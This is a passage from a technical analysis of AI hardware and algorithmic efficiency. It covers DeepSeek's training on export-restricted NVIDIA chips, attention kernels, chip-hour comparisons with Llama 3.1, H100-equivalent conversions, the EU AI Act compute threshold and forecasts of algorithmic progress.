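The four-server limit comes from the ratio of the two bandwidths. The report gives 50 GB/s for the network and 160 GB/s for NVLink, so in the time one copy of a token takes to reach a server, NVLink can deliver it to 3.2 experts there. (The 160 GB/s is probably the speed achieved in one direction, while the 400 GB/s in the table counts both.) With four servers, a token could use up to 13 experts without adding communication overhead. On the H100, NVLink would be about 7.2 times as fast as the network, and the same calculation gives 29 experts.

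If communication takes as long as computation and DualPipe hides all of it, the gain is 2. Its transfer ratio to the H100 depends on which link is the bottleneck. If it is NVLink, communication on the H100 would take only 44% as long as computation, so hiding it would give a gain of 1.44 and a transfer ratio of 0.72. If it is the network between servers, which NVIDIA's cuts didn't affect, the gain would still be 2 and the transfer ratio would be 1. DeepSeek's reports contain no H100 run that would show which case applies.

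Some of DualPipe's benefit doesn't depend on link speed. DeepSeek divided the model into 16 stages, and chips sit idle while the first batches move through them. If a backward step takes twice as long as a forward step, and half of that time is spent computing weight gradients, the report's formulas give an idle time of 45 forward steps for the common schedule and 14 for DualPipe. But an existing method, ZB1P, reduces the idle time to 15, so most of DualPipe's advantage over ZB1P must come from overlapping communication with computation.

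### Eight-bit training on the H800

The H800 kept the H100's full FP8 speed, and DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most matrix multiplications, though not for attention. Using 8-bit numbers theoretically doubles the speed of those multiplications. In trial runs that trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

The H800's matrix units keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. To work around this, DeepSeek's engineers moved the partial sums to the chip's ordinary 32-bit units after every 128 products.

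The weakness doesn't seem to be an export restriction, and the H100 presumably has it too. The speedup from FP8 should therefore carry over to the H100, H200 and H20, which are all twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The A100 and A800 would not get the speedup because they have no FP8 units.

FP8 also reduces communication. When V3 generates text, it sends each token to its experts in 8 bits and returns the results in 16. Zhao and colleagues calculate that one such exchange for 32 tokens takes 121 microseconds over a 50 GB/s network. It would take 161 microseconds with 16 bits in both directions. FP8 therefore gives a gain of 1.33 if communication limits the speed, and no gain if communication happens entirely during computation.

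### FlashMLA-ETAP on the H20

*FlashMLA-ETAP* (Dege, Luo and colleagues, 2025) redesigned FlashMLA for a server with eight H20s. Each chip handles 16 of DeepSeek-R1's 128 heads, which gives it 16 query rows per new token. The matrix instruction on this generation of chips processes at least 64 rows at a time, so FlashMLA fills the other 48 with padding and wastes three quarters of the arithmetic.

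ETAP computes KQᵀ instead of QKᵀ. This puts the thousands of stored tokens in the dimension that needs at least 64 entries, and the 16 query rows in the dimension that accepts any multiple of 8. The kernel transposes the output back once at the end.

For 16 requests at a time, Dege and colleagues measured these speeds on the H20:

| Stored tokens | FlashMLA (TFLOP/s) | ETAP (TFLOP/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
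| 512 | 9 | 13 | 1.44 |
| 65,536 | 32 | 89 | 2.78 |

With the longer text, the gain was 5.24 over FlashAttention-3 and 4.94 over FlashInfer, another attention library. The figure to use is the 2.78 gain over FlashMLA, because FlashMLA was the fastest of the three baselines.

Unlike FlashAttention, which saves memory traffic, ETAP saves arithmetic, so the roofline model predicts that ETAP will help most on a chip with slow arithmetic. With 16 rows, the job does about 30 useful operations per byte. The next table gives the highest useful speed, in TFLOP/s, that memory and arithmetic would each allow.

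| Chip | Memory limit | Arithmetic limit with padding | Arithmetic limit with ETAP | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 121 | 37 | 148 | 3.3 |
| H800 or H100 | 101 | 247 | 989 | 1.0 |
| H200 | 145 | 247 | 989 | 1.0 |

On the H20, padding makes the kernel compute-bound, and FlashMLA's 32 TFLOP/s is close to the limit of 37. ETAP removes the padding, and memory becomes the limit. On the other chips, memory is the limit even with padding, and the arithmetic units can process the padding while they wait for data. The predicted transfer ratio from the H20 to the H800 is about 0.3, meaning no gain on the H800. Dege and colleagues tested only the H20.

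The paper makes the H20 look weaker than it is. It lists the 16-bit rate of the H100 and H800 as 1,979 TFLOP/s, which assumes sparsity and is about 13 times the H20's rate. Their dense rate is 6.7 times the H20's.

The gain for a whole model is smaller. Dege and colleagues estimate that attention takes about 30% of the time when DeepSeek-V3 generates text with 16,000 stored tokens. At that length ETAP was 2.3 times as fast as FlashMLA, so by Amdahl's law, replacing FlashMLA with ETAP would make generation about 1.2 times as fast.

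### Training and inference on the H20

A compute-bound job should take 6.7 times as long on the H20 as on the H800, while a memory-bound job should take only 84% as long. Training is mostly compute-bound, and so is prefill, the stage in which a model reads a prompt. Decoding is more often memory-bound.

Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, runs DeepSeek-R1 on many H20s. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that each eight-chip server processes 16,500 tokens per second in prefill and 5,700 in decoding, with 4,096-token prompts. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, or about 74 billion operations excluding attention. Each chip therefore does about 153 TFLOP/s in prefill and 53 in decoding, which is 52% and 18% of the H20's 8-bit peak. This suggests that prefill would benefit greatly from an H800's faster arithmetic.

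Decoding isn't always memory-bound. Latent attention becomes compute-bound on the H20 at about 19 query rows, according to Li and Liu's formula. Ant Group keeps all 128 heads on each chip during decoding, so its attention kernel is far above that threshold.

Faster arithmetic helps even in decoding. Ant Group's 8-bit attention kernel was about 1.7 times as fast as the 16-bit FlashMLA, and it raised decoding throughput by 16.9% with 56 requests per chip. By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that attention took about 35% of decoding time before the change, close to Dege and colleagues' figure of 30%.

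On the H20, longer drafts in speculative decoding can raise or lower throughput, depending on how many requests the chip is handling. The model drafts several tokens with little computation and then checks them all in one step, which uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Increasing the draft from two tokens to four raised throughput from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one request per chip. With 32 requests, longer drafts lowered it from 675 to 554, because the chip had no idle arithmetic units left. An H800 could probably handle more requests before longer drafts reduced its throughput, but Ant Group's tests did not include one.

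### The estimated performance gap

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate how much the export rules limit buyers by comparing the TPP of NVIDIA's B300 with that of the best chip the rules let them buy. The gap was 23.6-fold when that chip was the H20, and it fell to 3.54-fold once the United States agreed to allow H200 exports. It was also 3.54-fold under the 2022 rules, because the H800 has the same TPP as the H200.

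The estimate assumes that the controls work and that no company outside them sells a comparable chip. It also compares only peak TPP, and other measures give very different gaps. The per-dollar figures below come from the same study, and the middle two rows from the chips' specifications.

| Measure | B300 compared with H20 | B300 compared with H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak TPP | 23.6 | 3.54 |
| 16-bit arithmetic rate | 15 | 2.3 |
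| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| TPP per dollar | 5.16 | 2.57 |

The TPP gap is larger than the 16-bit gap because a chip's TPP is the highest value it reaches in any number format. The study's ratios imply a TPP of about 56,000 for the B300, which corresponds to 14,000 TFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers. The H20 and H200 have no 4-bit floating-point units, so they reach their highest TPP at 8 or 16 bits. For a developer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic, the relevant gaps are 15-fold for the H20 and 2.3-fold for the H200.

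The gap in actual speed also depends on software. In the GPT-2-sized benchmark, the roofline model estimates that standard attention takes 10.1 milliseconds on the H20 and 5.0 on the unrestricted B200, a twofold gap. With FlashAttention, the times fall to 6.5 and 0.55 milliseconds, a twelvefold gap. FlashAttention is therefore about 1.6 times as fast as standard attention on the H20 and about 9 times as fast on the B200.

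## Comparing whole training runs made on different chips

Developers often publish the number of chip-hours a training run took. Sanderson and colleagues used these figures to compare DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model of similar ability. They divided Meta's 30.84 million H100-hours by DeepSeek's 2.788 million H800-hours to get a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 11. Chip-hours alone don't show whether DeepSeek needed fewer operations or got more out of each chip.

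### From chip-hours to operations

The number of operations in a training run is

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times P \times u$$

where P is the chip's peak rate and u is utilisation over the whole run. Developers often leave out u. If they publish the model's size and the amount of training data, there is a second estimate that doesn't involve the chip at all:

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

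The factor of 6 consists of two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Dividing the second estimate by the chip-seconds gives the speed each chip achieved, which can be compared with its peak speed to find its utilisation.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Meta's total. Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 H100s, which reached 380 to 430 TFLOP/s each. At 400 TFLOP/s, the run would have taken 26.3 million GPU-hours. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a copy of Meta's model card, lists 30.84 million for this run.

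The extra 4.5 million hours were probably spent on things that the steady training speed doesn't account for. Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs alone, and the hours may also cover later training stages. Over all the hours, each chip averaged 341 TFLOP/s, or 35% of its 16-bit peak, below the 38–43% that Meta reports. Either figure is usable, but multiplying a utilisation measured during smooth running by all the hours will overstate the total computation.

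The factor of 6 also leaves out attention. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, with texts of 4,096 tokens. Six operations per parameter gives 222 and 2,430 billion. The dimensions of V3's 61 layers imply that attention with a causal mask adds about 31 billion, which accounts for V3's gap. NVIDIA's Llama benchmark uses a higher count of 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for a text of 8,192 tokens. That is 2,650 billion per token, 9% more than six per parameter gives, apparently because the texts are longer and NVIDIA doesn't halve the attention term for the mask.

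The simple formula undercounts the computation for long texts because it leaves out attention. After the main pre-training, DeepSeek trained V3 on texts of 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens. The batch sizes in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* imply that this stage used about 126 billion tokens. It took 119,000 chip-hours, five times as many per token as before. The simple formula gives a speed of only 65 TFLOP/s per chip, while including attention raises this to about 246. The stage is small enough to ignore in V3's total, but the count would need to include attention for a run that used long texts throughout.

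### Where the factor of 11 comes from

The table below uses the simple formula and each model's total chip-hours. The ratio is always the larger number divided by the smaller.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (billion) | 37 | 405 | 10.9 |
| Tokens (trillion) | 14.8 | 15.6 | 1.05 |
| Operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| Chip-hours (million) | 2.788 | 30.84 | 11.1 |
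| Speed per chip (TFLOP/s) | 327 | 341 | 1.04 |
| Share of 16-bit peak | 33% | 35% | |

DeepSeek needed 11.5 times fewer operations than Meta, and its chips did 4% less useful work per second, so it used 11.1 times fewer chip-hours. With Zhao and colleagues' counts, which include attention, the ratio of operations falls to 10.3, and DeepSeek's chips did 7% more useful work per second than Meta's. On either count, the difference in operations explains nearly all of the 11-fold difference in chip-hours.

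Nearly all of the difference in operation count comes from the number of active parameters. V3 is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, while Llama uses all of its parameters. Josephson attributes V3's efficiency to its mixture of experts, multi-head latent attention and mixed-precision training. Of these, only the mixture of experts can explain the lower operation count. Latent attention mainly saves memory when the model generates text, and lower precision makes operations faster without reducing their number.

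Each of DeepSeek's H800s did about as much useful work as each of Meta's H100s, which is 17–19% of the H800's peak for 8-bit arithmetic (FP8). That peak is twice the H800's 16-bit peak, and Meta's utilisation figures are for 16-bit arithmetic. If FP8 had doubled V3's speed and nothing else had differed, each H800 should have done about twice as much useful work as each H100. The result doesn't show that FP8 contributed nothing, because other differences between the runs could have offset its benefit.

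The advantage of FP8 was probably cancelled by communication between experts, the H800's slower links, the processors that DeepSeek set aside for communication, and the parts of the model that stayed at 16 bits. Without FP8, V3 might have taken up to twice as long to train, which would put the ratio of chip-hours between 5.5 and 11. Speed per chip was nearly equal because these losses offset the gain from FP8, so it might not be on other hardware. On A100s, which have no FP8 units, DeepSeek would have lost the gain and kept some of the losses.

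The operation ratio, by contrast, would be the same on any chip that could train both models.

### What the comparison leaves out

A ratio of operations is a CEG only if the two models perform equally well. DeepSeek tested both base models (before any training to follow instructions) with its own evaluation software.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting varied text (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 |
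| MMLU, exam questions | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| MATH, competition problems | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval, programming | 65.2 | 54.9 |
| HellaSwag, everyday reasoning | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| RACE-High, reading comprehension | 51.3 | 56.8 |

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 is clearly better than Llama at mathematics and programming but worse at reading comprehension. Llama is also slightly ahead on text prediction, the measure closest to the training loss. The CEG therefore has no single correct value. It would be somewhat below the ratio of operations if based on loss, and above it, perhaps by a lot, if based on mathematics.

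Part of V3's lead in mathematics may come from its data. DeepSeek used a larger share of mathematical and programming text than it did for its previous model. Meta's mix was about 25% mathematics and reasoning and 17% code. DeepSeek gives no matching percentages, so outsiders can't separate the effects of the data and the design.

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict two tokens at a time. In DeepSeek's test on a model with 229 billion parameters, this raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7. Based on the model's dimensions, the extra prediction layer adds roughly 4% to the number of operations, and the figure of 37 billion active parameters probably doesn't include that layer.

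Sanderson and colleagues compared the instruction-following versions, which are even harder to match. DeepSeek trained V3's final version partly on reasoning produced by one of its R1 models. The 2.788 million hours cover V3's own training but not the chip time used to build that R1 model.

DeepSeek also excludes earlier research and test runs from the total, but the report gives enough detail to estimate a few of them. It describes three sets of comparisons, which test FP8, two-token prediction and a method of balancing the load between experts. Each set has two small runs and two larger ones, trained on between half a trillion and 1.3 trillion tokens. If no run was used in two comparisons, the twelve together took about 6 × 10²³ operations, a fifth as many as the final run. The experiments that DeepSeek didn't describe could add much more. DeepSeek's cost figure of $5.576 million, which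 assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour, also excludes the earlier research and test runs.

Meta's figures are also for finished models, so the omission doesn't obviously bias the ratio. It matters more to anyone using V3's hours to estimate what a developer would need to build such a model from scratch.

The ratio also depends on the choice of baseline. Meta's scaling experiments suggested that the best dense model for its budget would have 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, almost exactly what it built, so a poorly chosen size doesn't inflate the ratio. But Meta chose a dense model over a mixture of experts because it expected training to be more stable. The factor of 11 therefore compares the choices of two companies that could both have used a mixture of experts.

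Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that differences in chips and in other techniques confound their figure. They consider a factor of 7 more reliable for mixtures of experts. It comes from Google's Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times as fast as a dense model with the same number of operations per token.

### H100-equivalents

Analysts who want to add up a company's or a country's chips face a similar problem. They usually convert each type into H100-equivalents by its peak rate:

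$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \sum_i n_i \times \frac{P_i}{P_{\text{H100}}}$$

Here nᵢ is the number of chips of type i and Pᵢ is the peak rate of each one at a chosen precision, usually 16-bit. An H20 has 15% of the H100's 16-bit peak, so 100,000 H20s count as about 15,000 H100s.

The same formula works with memory bandwidth in place of the peak rate. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI, lists the specifications of Huawei's Ascend chips alongside those of NVIDIA's. The table converts one chip of each type into H100-equivalents by peak rate and by memory bandwidth.

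| Chip | By 16-bit peak | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| Ascend 910B | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| B200 | 2.28 | 2.39 |

The choice of measure hardly matters for the B200, but it changes the H20's value eightfold. The 100,000 H20s count as 15,000 H100s by one measure and 119,000 by the other. The first measure is a better guide to training, and the second to memory-bound text generation. Neither accounts for the links between chips, so the H800 scores exactly 1.

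Blablová and Rahman report estimates that about a million NVIDIA chips legally reached China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. By peak rate, the NVIDIA chips were equivalent to 150,000 H100s if all were H20s and a million if all were H800s. By bandwidth, the range is only 1.0 to 1.2 million H100s. Huawei's chips were equivalent to about 76,000 H100s by peak rate and 96,000 by bandwidth. Estimates of Huawei's share of the total therefore depend on the unit used and on the mix of NVIDIA chips, which analysts don't know precisely.

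The comparison also depends on numerical precision. The 910C and the A100 lack FP8 units, so for a model trained in FP8, a 910C is worth at best 0.38 of an H100 instead of 0.76, and an A100 is worth 0.16 instead of 0.32.

Achieved speed would be a better basis for comparison than peak speed if enough measurements existed. Blablová and Rahman cite DeepSeek's testing, in which the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance and so would count as 0.6 of an H100. They then multiply 60% by the H100's peak to get 593 TFLOP/s, or about 80% of the 910C's peak. That step seems doubtful, since the H100 doesn't reach its peak either. In tests they cite from the research firm SemiAnalysis, H100s achieved 700 to 750 TFLOP/s on large matrix multiplications. If DeepSeek compared achieved speeds, the 910C reached 420 to 450 TFLOP/s, or 56–60% of its peak.

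The value of 0.6 is the same under either interpretation because it is a ratio of two speeds on the same task. The ratio may be different for another task or for a training run across thousands of chips.

### Tracking compute in finer detail

These discrepancies are a reason not to rely on any single total. Chips also differ more in design than they did when NVIDIA's and Google's dominated the field. For example, Groq's inference chips keep the model's data in on-chip memory and have no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a conversion by HBM bandwidth would count them as zero, even though they move data much faster than a B200.

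One proposal is for analysts to keep a separate estimate for each kind of architecture, record what limits that architecture (for instance memory capacity, manufacturing or software), and revise the estimate when engineers overcome the limit. The estimates could then include the difference between peak and achieved speed, which a count of chips misses. However, the results would be harder to add up, and some of the necessary measurements are private. For the next few years, while most AI chips are still GPUs or similar chips, a reasonable compromise is to publish three totals for each fleet, based on peak rate, bandwidth and, where tests exist, achieved speed.

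Blablová and Rahman's comparison lists peak 16-bit speed, price, power, memory size, memory bandwidth and link bandwidth separately. The 910B had about the same peak speed per dollar as the H100, but they warn that its slower memory and links make it less useful for large modern models.

### Training on Huawei's chips

The same arithmetic can test claims about training on Chinese hardware. Huawei has trained its Pangu models on Ascend chips, and Ant Group has trained its Ling models on lower-specification hardware. Developers report the speed and utilisation of such runs, and outsiders rarely have the logs to confirm the figures. But outsiders can check a claim for consistency if the developer publishes the chip model, chip-hours, active parameters and number of training tokens.

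The chip's peak rate has to be clear too. Blablová and Rahman give 752 TFLOP/s for the 910C, while the figures in Huawei's AMLA paper imply 707 TFLOP/s for an Ascend 910 with two dies. Using the lower figure would raise the calculated utilisation by 6% without any change in speed.

As of July 2025, few developers had trained large models this way. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 used Western chips. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024. Huawei's own disclosed runs used several thousand chips each, far fewer than the largest Western clusters. There were also unconfirmed rumours that DeepSeek had trained a model on the 910B.

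Several thousand Ascend chips could still train a model like V3. Suppose a developer has 6,000 910Bs, each with a peak of 376 TFLOP/s, and reaches 30% utilisation:

1. Together the chips do 6,000 × 376 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 6.8 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second.
2. V3's pre-training took 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, including attention.
3. Dividing the second number by the first gives 5.5 million seconds, or 63 days.

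DeepSeek's run took 54 days on 2,048 H800s. The Ascend run would take 127 days at 15% utilisation, and a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 650 days even at 30%.

Utilisation is the uncertain part. Blablová and Rahman say it has historically been poor in large clusters of Huawei chips, and that developers often find Huawei's software unstable and badly documented. A fast attention kernel on one Ascend chip, like those described earlier, doesn't show how well thousands of chips work together.

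Blablová and Rahman also calculate that Huawei's chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year. That matches what 400,000 chips, Huawei's reported production target for 2025, could perform if all were 910Cs running at peak all year. At 35% of peak, the average Meta achieved on H100s, the total would be about 3.3 × 10²⁷, or about 2.5 × 10²⁷ if half the chips were 910Bs.

### Utilisation and the European threshold

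An estimate of training compute can have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. The European Commission's guidance lets developers use either method described above, multiplying hardware hours by peak rate and utilisation or counting the operations from the model's design and data.

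The hardware method is only as accurate as the utilisation. An error in utilisation passes straight through to the total, so assuming 40% for V3 when the true figure was 33% would make the estimate 21% too high. Larger errors come from combining a utilisation with the wrong peak rate. These are the results for V3's 2.788 million hours:

| Peak rate used | Utilisation used | Estimated operations |
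|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 33% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 16-bit | 40% | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit | 33% | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit | 100% | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |

The third row doubles the total because the 33% was relative to the 16-bit peak. V3's utilisation was about 17% relative to the 8-bit peak, and using that figure gives the right total. The last row leaves out utilisation, which puts V3 at twice the threshold when it was really at about a third of it. Using the peak rate for sparse matrices would double that total again.

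Llama 3.1 405B is above the 10²⁵-operation threshold on any plausible assumption, since its utilisation would have to be below 9% to put it under. Errors matter most for runs that could fall on either side of the threshold. An H100 run in 16-bit arithmetic reaches 10²⁵ operations after 5.6 million hours at 50% utilisation, but only after 28 million hours at 10%. A run of 10 million hours exceeds the threshold only if utilisation was above 28%, so a regulator would want the developer's parameter and token counts as a check.

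## Using the estimates in forecasts and export policy

Forecasters usually start from an estimate of how fast algorithms improve across the whole field, rather than from one kernel, and multiply it by the growth in computing. Hernandez and Brown (2020) observed in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply. Multiplying the two estimates is valid only if no improvement is counted in both, so a forecaster needs to know whether a field-wide estimate already includes the gains from kernels like FlashAttention.

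### What the field-wide estimates count

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected test results for over 400 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and had enough information to use about 231. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters and the amount of data:

$$L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\,\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,\beta}}$$

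A, B, α and β are constants. N_eff and D_eff are the actual parameter count N and token count D, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication. A newer model can therefore reach the same loss with fewer parameters or less data. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the two growth factors multiply. If effective parameters grew 1.3-fold a year and effective data 2.1-fold, effective compute would grow 2.7-fold a year.

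By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total reduction by a factor of about 22,000, though no two models in the data differ by that much.

A kernel that only raises utilisation changes neither N nor D, so it doesn't directly add to the 22,000 figure. It can add indirectly by making longer texts practical, as FlashAttention did, because models predict a token better when they can see more of the text before it. Ho and colleagues didn't control for text length, and they roughly estimate that longer texts reduced loss each year by 10–60% as much as algorithmic progress did.

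Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also count training operations, but use 38 benchmarks in place of text prediction. They put 179 models on a single capability scale and assume that

$$\text{capability} = k \log(\text{training operations}) + b$$

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, give an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The operations needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 a year. The range runs from 1 to 50, mostly because the three families give different values of k.

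The calculation also assumes that k stays fixed as algorithms improve, so that small and large runs gain equally. According to the paper, progress might be faster at 10²⁵ operations than at 10²¹, but there was too little data to test this.

### What remains after dividing out hardware prices

The earlier price-based estimate of about a factor of 3 a year comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025). They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price on offer, based on prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that improved on earlier ones in score or price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year.

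Part of that fall comes from competition, so the analysis was repeated with open models, which any company can host and which should sell at close to cost. The factor was 4.60 on a test of graduate-level science and 4.68 on competition mathematics. Dividing by the improvement in hardware prices reduced these factors to 3.22 and 3.28.

The adjustment for hardware prices is probably slightly too large. It divides by 1.43, which assumes that the cost of a given level of hardware performance falls by 30% a year. The Epoch AI page cited for this is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which would mean dividing by 1.3 and would leave an adjusted factor of 3.5 to 3.6. The difference is small next to the 90% interval for the science test, which runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The choice of models matters more, since including all open models gave an adjusted factor of 0.85 on that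 test, which is no gain.

*The Price of Progress* describes the remainder as a fall in the operations needed for a task. But the remainder is based on prices, so it also includes kernel gains on whatever chips the companies with the lowest prices use, and any fall in those companies' profit margins.

| Estimate | What falls | Factor per year | Includes kernel gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training operations for equal loss | 2.7 (1.8–6.4) | Only through longer texts |
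| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training operations for equal capability | 6 (1–50) | Not directly |
| *The Price of Progress*, science test | Price for an equal score, net of hardware | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | Yes |

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without additional chips or researchers. In his model, this requires efficiency to grow faster than research effort. It also requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough, which his central estimate comfortably satisfies. He pools the 3.22 above with three estimates from training and gets efficiency growth of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, compared with 0.86 for research effort. The ratio is 1.07, so a slightly lower efficiency estimate would reverse his result.

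The ratio falls below 1 if efficiency grows about 6% a year more slowly. A kernel that doubles the speed of attention makes a large model about 8% faster at ordinary text lengths, so one such kernel a year could move the central estimate across 1. Tadepalli holds the number of chips fixed, so kernel gains belong in his efficiency rate, but training estimates that count operations leave them out. The ratio's 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52, so crossing 1 wouldn't mean much by itself. Tadepalli finds that learning the true efficiency rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs, more than learning everything else in the model would.

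### How a forecaster counts a kernel twice

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 H100s, which could do 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations in that time at their 16-bit peak. Better kernels have recently raised utilisation from 30% to 40%, a time-based gain of 1.33, and other research has cut the operations needed for a given loss by a factor of 3. A forecaster wants to estimate the run's effective compute, meaning the number of operations needed to produce the same model with last year's algorithms.

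| | Kernel counted in utilisation | Kernel counted as software | Kernel counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Operations | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Software factor | 3 | 3 × 1.33 = 4 | 4 |
| Effective compute | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 12.3 × 10²⁵ |

The first two columns are both correct. The mistake in the last column is easy to make because the two numbers often come from different publications, a report of achieved speed and a survey of software progress.

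The right utilisation figure to use with a software factor depends on how the factor was measured. A factor based on operation counts can safely be combined with the utilisation developers achieve in the forecast year. A factor based on prices already includes rising utilisation, so it should be combined with utilisation in the starting year. If better kernels contributed 10% a year to the price-based gain, combining that gain with rising utilisation would overstate effective compute by a factor of 1.6 after five years.

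Gains from low-precision arithmetic can also be counted twice. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that formats such as 16-bit numbers raised hardware performance per dollar by up to a factor of ten. If a forecaster uses a chip's peak 8-bit performance and also counts 8-bit training as a twofold software gain, the forecast will treat a twofold improvement as fourfold.

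The opposite mistake is to leave kernels out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in hardware per dollar with the algorithmic factor of about 3 from 2024. The cost of a given capability then falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, or 59 over three years, so the paper argues that inspectors would have to monitor more and more hardware. If the 1.3 refers to peak speeds, neither number includes gains in utilisation, which would make the cost fall even faster.

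### Why separate gains don't simply multiply

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

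Most components made little difference. Rotary embedding gave a 1.44x gain, a newer activation function (the non-linear step within a layer) 1.17x, moving layer normalisation earlier in each layer 1.87x, and a newer optimiser 1.67x. Changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how fast the parameters change during training, gave a gain of less than 5%.

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The separate gains, including the one from switching to a transformer, multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9, so multiplying overstated it by a factor of 2.7. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car may run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, which makes the newer engine look more valuable than it was.

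The size of the overstatement is uncertain because the 7.9 comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes, while the separate gains come from single small models. For four of the changes made since 2017, multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55, but the combined gain is 2.7 in single training runs and 1.33 from the fitted curves. A forecaster who has separate measurements for several techniques should look for a test of all of them together, or treat the product as an upper limit.

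### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The total efficiency gain at small scale is about 76-fold, even including other papers' estimates for better data, better tokenisers (which split text into tokens) and mixtures of experts. To explain the rest of the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of up to about 30 million parameters and fitted a curve to each. The part of the loss that training can reduce fell as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers, where C is training compute.

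These exponents determine how the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) changes with scale. A transformer that matches an LSTM trained with compute C needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The gain is C divided by the transformer's compute, so it grows as C^0.28, and a hundredfold increase in C multiplies it by about 3.6. This agrees with the measured gains. An LSTM needs roughly a hundred times as much compute to reach a loss of 4.4 as to reach 5.3, and the gain rises from 7.9 to 29 between those losses, a factor of about 3.7.

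At 2017 compute levels, the curves give a gain of about 77. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a figure of 60, which they attribute to the 2024 paper. But that paper quotes 61 as Hernandez and Brown's result for translation. Its own estimate for the transformer is 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 46, so the two studies disagree more than the comparison suggests.

Extending the curves to 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360, which has three parts:

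- 352 from replacing LSTMs with early transformers;
- 3.7 from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, published with DeepMind's Chinchilla model in 2022;
- 2.6 from everything else, including mixtures of experts.

The first two factors depend on scale and multiply to about 1,300. On a logarithmic scale, they account for 88% of the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain (log 1,300 / log 3,360).

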